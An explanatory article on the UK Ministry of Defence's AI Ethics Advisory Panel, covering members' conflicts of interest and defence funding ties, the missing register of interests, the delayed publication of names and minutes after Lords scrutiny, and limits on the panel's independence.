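On a government web page in August 2026, the Ministry of Defence still described the panel in the present tense, as a body that met "several times a year" under the Second Permanent Secretary. The page is weak evidence that the panel still existed, because its description of the chair had been doubtful since at least December 2025. The last meeting with published minutes was on 3 December 2025, and it is uncertain whether the panel met again before the new group reportedly took over.

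## Outside interests, secrecy and independence

Lord Browne, a former Defence Secretary, questioned Taddeo about the panel's membership when she gave evidence to the Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee in April 2023. He called it a "hybrid panel" and said that some members' interests were obvious and that the people from industry might well have some, but that the academics' interests were much harder to see. He asked whether anyone had asked her about her interests when she joined, and whether the MOD or the government had funded research by academics on the panel. The committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) also records his complaint that he could find nothing about what members had discussed.

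Taddeo answered the question about funding only for herself, saying she had "a clear, but not secret, conflict of interest" because Dstl paid for part of her research. She left the other questions for the MOD, so the committee did not learn from her whether officials had ever asked her to declare that interest, or which of her colleagues had defence money. Alexander Blanchard, who gave evidence beside her and later spoke to the panel as a guest, was also a Dstl fellow at the Alan Turing Institute. Two of the three witnesses that morning thus held Dstl fellowships. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the MOD would have struggled to find British specialists in this field with no link to defence funding.

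Asked whether she was comfortable on such a panel, Taddeo said the MOD had set it up in good faith and its members had autonomy in their discussions. She thought defence organisations without such panels tend to reduce ethics to security and safety, or leave it to practitioners who may not understand the trade-offs. But she agreed that the MOD should be more open about the panel's work, and said this came up "whenever we meet".

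She also hoped that nobody would think the panel was enough. She wanted a separate board "with a stick, so to speak", which could veto or review operations. She also wanted expert help in turning the principles into practical criteria. When Lord Browne asked whether an independent and transparent body should review how the MOD applied its principles and report its findings, Taddeo and Blanchard both said yes.

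Her evidence is useful partly because she publicly criticised the government while taking Dstl's money. She told the committee that states had defined autonomous weapons "cynically", and that the government's approach to regulating AI might leave too little regulation in defence. Drone Wars UK emphasised that these concerns came from an insider close to the MOD, not from campaigners. But her testimony can't show how freely other members spoke in private, or whether Dstl's money influenced which questions she studied.

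### Ties to defence and government

Some of the ten outside members had much closer ties to the MOD than others. The ties below come from the panel's minutes and membership lists and from evidence to Parliament. None is evidence of misconduct, and members may have had other interests that do not appear in these sources.

| Outside member | Documented tie or position |
|---|---|
| Taddeo | Dstl funded part of her research; Dstl ethics fellow |
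| Whetham | Led a team that won a Dstl contract in 2024 |
| Colosimo | Works for BAE Systems, a major MOD supplier |
| Ekelhof | Exchange officer at the US Department of Defense |
| Peter Lee | RAF chaplain from 2001 to 2008; UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), a public research funder outside the MOD, paid for his drone project |
| Ramchurn | Directed a UKRI research programme |
| Goldstaub | Chaired the AI Council, which advised the government |
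| Jaya-Ratnam | Runs DIEM Analytics; the panel's records do not list its customers |
| Moyes | Runs Article 36, which campaigns for rules on autonomous weapons; the panel's records do not list its funders |
| Akande | Oxford academic; no defence tie in the panel's records |

Taddeo presented her Dstl-commissioned research to the panel eight days before the Lords hearing. The research was meant to supply evidence to "underpin the MOD's policy making", according to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Readout and Actions* (2023). Dstl was therefore paying her to study the same policy she advised the MOD on as a panel member. She told the other members that Dstl had commissioned the work, so they could take that into account. Outsiders had less information, because the MOD listed her Dstl fellowship beside her name in April 2023, left it out in May 2024 and put it back that September.

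Whetham's tie was a contract to develop an AI ethics training tool. Dstl invited bids in spring 2024, and his team at King's College London won with a partner called Compass Ethics. When he presented the project to the panel that September, members advised him to pitch the tool as a help to developers. Paul Lincoln, who chaired the meeting, thought it could also help train the MOD's senior leaders. The panel was thus advising on a product that the MOD was buying from one of the panel's own members. The MOD disclosed the contract in the minutes and noted that the selection was competitive, but did not give the price or the number of bidders. Whetham's team had already made a widely used set of military ethics cards, which is enough to explain why it won.

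Colosimo's interest was obvious from his job title, but it mattered more in some discussions than in others. He and Jaya-Ratnam both attended in May 2024, when officials asked for advice on how the MOD should buy AI systems quickly for urgent operations. As a BAE Systems engineer, Colosimo knew what suppliers could deliver, but his employer could also gain or lose from the rules. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024) record one person arguing that a small island nation needs an agile procurement model and another doubting that it was right to trade reliability for speed. The minutes do not name either speaker, so readers cannot tell whether members with commercial interests argued differently from the rest.

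Ekelhof attended in a personal capacity, but she still worked for the Pentagon. Peter Lee had left the RAF more than a decade before the panel first met. The MOD's membership lists give current posts and a few former ones, but not his RAF service. It is public because James Cartlidge, the minister for defence procurement, mentioned it to the Lords committee in September 2023, after asking whether any clergy sat on the panel.

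Moyes had a different kind of interest, since a campaigner wants a particular policy to succeed. According to the AI in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Lincoln said at the same hearing that the panel included "critics of government policy" to keep it balanced. He did not name them, but Moyes is the most obvious candidate.

These ties show which members might have had something to lose by displeasing the MOD. They don't show that anyone held back, and members' views did not divide neatly along these lines. In July 2022 Whetham, a military ethicist, argued that people must not see the principles as obstacles. Drone Wars UK replied that ethical principles are pointless if they never get in the way of unethical conduct. But Ekelhof, a Pentagon exchange officer, had asked the MOD at the first meeting to present its principles as enabling effective AI, and Moyes, an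 arms campaigner, had argued that more ethical AI should often work better. Defence funding is a poor explanation for a view that members with such different backgrounds shared.

### The rule on declaring interests

The terms of reference required members to disclose any conflict of interest before taking part in panel business, and required the MOD to publish these conflicts with its other information about the panel. Officials were less strict at the first meeting. They told members to state conflicts upfront and said a conflict might mean missing part of a meeting, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2021).

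By July 2022 members seem to have thought that they did not yet have to declare any interests. They were discussing whether the panel should take on more formal policy-making powers, and the Ministry of Defence recorded that they would have to declare an interest in companies they were associated with if it did. But the terms already required them to do this as advisers. Perhaps they had told officials privately and were thinking of a public declaration, though the terms required publication too.

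In May 2024, more than three years after the panel's first meeting, officials told members that the secretariat would contact them to compile their conflicts of interest. This suggests that the Ministry of Defence (MOD) still had no complete list. The minutes of the next three meetings do not mention the subject again. The MOD's web page about the panel has the terms of reference, membership and minutes, but nothing about members' interests. The MOD may have collected the declarations and kept them private, but there is no sign that it ever published a register.

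The minutes from October 2021 onwards, which have no redactions, don't record any member declaring an interest or leaving the room for an item. Officials blacked out parts of the earlier minutes, so a declaration could be missing from those. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's own advisory board handled this better. Its minutes show that at one remote meeting the interim chair confirmed that members had no new interests to declare. The MOD's panel could have done the same at the start of each meeting, and it would have taken only a few seconds.

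A register of interests would have been most useful for the members about whom least is known. Colosimo's job at an arms company is already public. But without a register, the public cannot fully answer Lord Browne's question about the academics, or the questions of who buys from DIEM Analytics and who funds Article 36.

### How the names and minutes became public

The MOD did not at first disclose the panel's existence or membership. Officials told the first meeting that they would do so later, after consulting members. Under the terms of reference, the secretariat would take minutes but not publish them, although people could request them under freedom of information law. Outside members could talk publicly about military AI in general, but they could not share the panel's papers without permission or disclose its discussions beyond what the MOD had made public.

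In October 2021, panel members told officials that the MOD needed to publish their names, and officials agreed to make sure it did, according to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minute* (2021). The MOD published the names when it released its policy statement in June 2022, fifteen months after the panel first met.

The panel's minutes took longer to become public. After Lord Browne had questioned Taddeo, the committee's chair reminded the witnesses that parliamentary privilege protected them from legal action over what they told Parliament. Taddeo said she hoped not to use it. She explained how the panel worked but revealed little of what her colleagues had said. That August, Drone Wars UK published the terms of reference and the minutes of the first five meetings, which it had obtained through a freedom of information request. The group accused MOD officials of giving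 lip service to transparency without understanding it.

A month later the MOD changed its policy. At the September 2023 meeting Lincoln told members that interest in the panel was growing and that the MOD wanted to publish its minutes. Attendees also agreed to work towards a transparency report that would "capture the breadth of panel discussions", according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2023). By then, members had been asking for more openness for two years. The timing suggests that the Lords inquiry and the freedom of information release prompted the change, though the minutes do not give the MOD's reasons in full.

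The minister followed this up in a letter, which the Lords committee published on 16 November as *Letter from James Cartlidge MP Minister of State for Defence Procurement* (2023). According to the summary in the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024) for January, the MOD said in the letter that it was exploring whether to publish the panel's terms, membership and minutes, and perhaps an annual transparency report.

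In its report that December, the committee noted the government's claim that transparency and challenge were central to its approach, but said "we have not found this yet to be the case". It called on the government to publish the panel's terms of reference, membership, agendas and minutes, and an annual transparency report. It also wanted the panel to review how the armed forces apply ethical principles in armed conflict, and to cover autonomous weapons. The committee did not ask for a register of interests, although Lord Browne had raised the subject.

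The government replied in February 2024 that it had "more to do". It promised to publish the panel's terms, membership and the minutes of its first six meetings shortly, but said only that it was examining options for regular transparency reports. It also said that the panel's terms already covered armed conflict and autonomous weapons (Ministry of Defence, *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords*, 2024). In a Lords debate that April, a speaker welcomed the government's review of the panel's role and called transparency "key" to keeping public confidence (Parallel Parliament, 2024). The MOD had published the earlier minutes by the May meeting, and then published those of each later meeting.

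Officials blacked out most of Taddeo's April 2023 presentation, and much of the discussion that followed, in the copies of the documents that the MOD put online. The minutes written after the MOD decided to publish have no blacked-out passages, so the arguments are easier to follow, but readers usually can't tell who made them or how many members agreed. Lord Browne might have accepted this, since he had told Taddeo he cared less about who said what, but the missing names make it harder to judge whether a member's interests affected their advice.

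The transparency report seems never to have appeared. None of the minutes after January 2024 mentions it.

### Independence on a panel run by officials

Critics of the panel's design object that MOD officials chose the members, ran the meetings, wrote the minutes and decided what to do with the advice. Lincoln, who answered the Lords committee's question about how the panel worked, chaired the panel and was also responsible to ministers for putting the MOD's AI strategy into practice. Drone Wars UK thought the MOD was wary of giving outsiders too much of a say.

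Most of the panel members at the July 2022 meeting wanted to keep the panel informal because they thought this protected their independence and allowed open discussion. An adviser with no formal role doesn't have to defend the department's decisions and can speak bluntly to the officials who make them. But informality did less to protect the panel from the MOD's influence, since officials could still decide whom to invite, what to put on the agenda and how long to wait before the next meeting.

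Peter Lee saw that the MOD might also benefit from its advisers' reputations. At a meeting in April 2023, he said that any annual report by the panel should include challenging voices, which would make it look less uniform but more credible. He also said that the public shouldn't hold members accountable for what the department did. Damian Parmenter, who chaired the meeting, agreed and called the panel an "independent, critical friend". The MOD later planned a transparency report about the panel, not one in which members could publish their disagreements. Without a report of their own, members had no agreed way to say publicly, as a panel, where they thought the MOD had gone wrong. In its reply to the Lords, the government cited its "independent expert panel" as evidence of the UK's openness to challenge.

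A body with real power over the MOD would have needed a different design from the panel's. The panel discussed an independent board to check the MOD's use of AI as early as October 2021, and in January 2024 officials said they were considering what they could learn from Taddeo's proposal for an ethics board. The closest thing to such a board in the later minutes is the risk assessment toolkit that Dstl presented in September 2024, which requires more senior approval for projects with high ethical risks. That requirement could stop a bad project, but the decision would stay inside the MOD.
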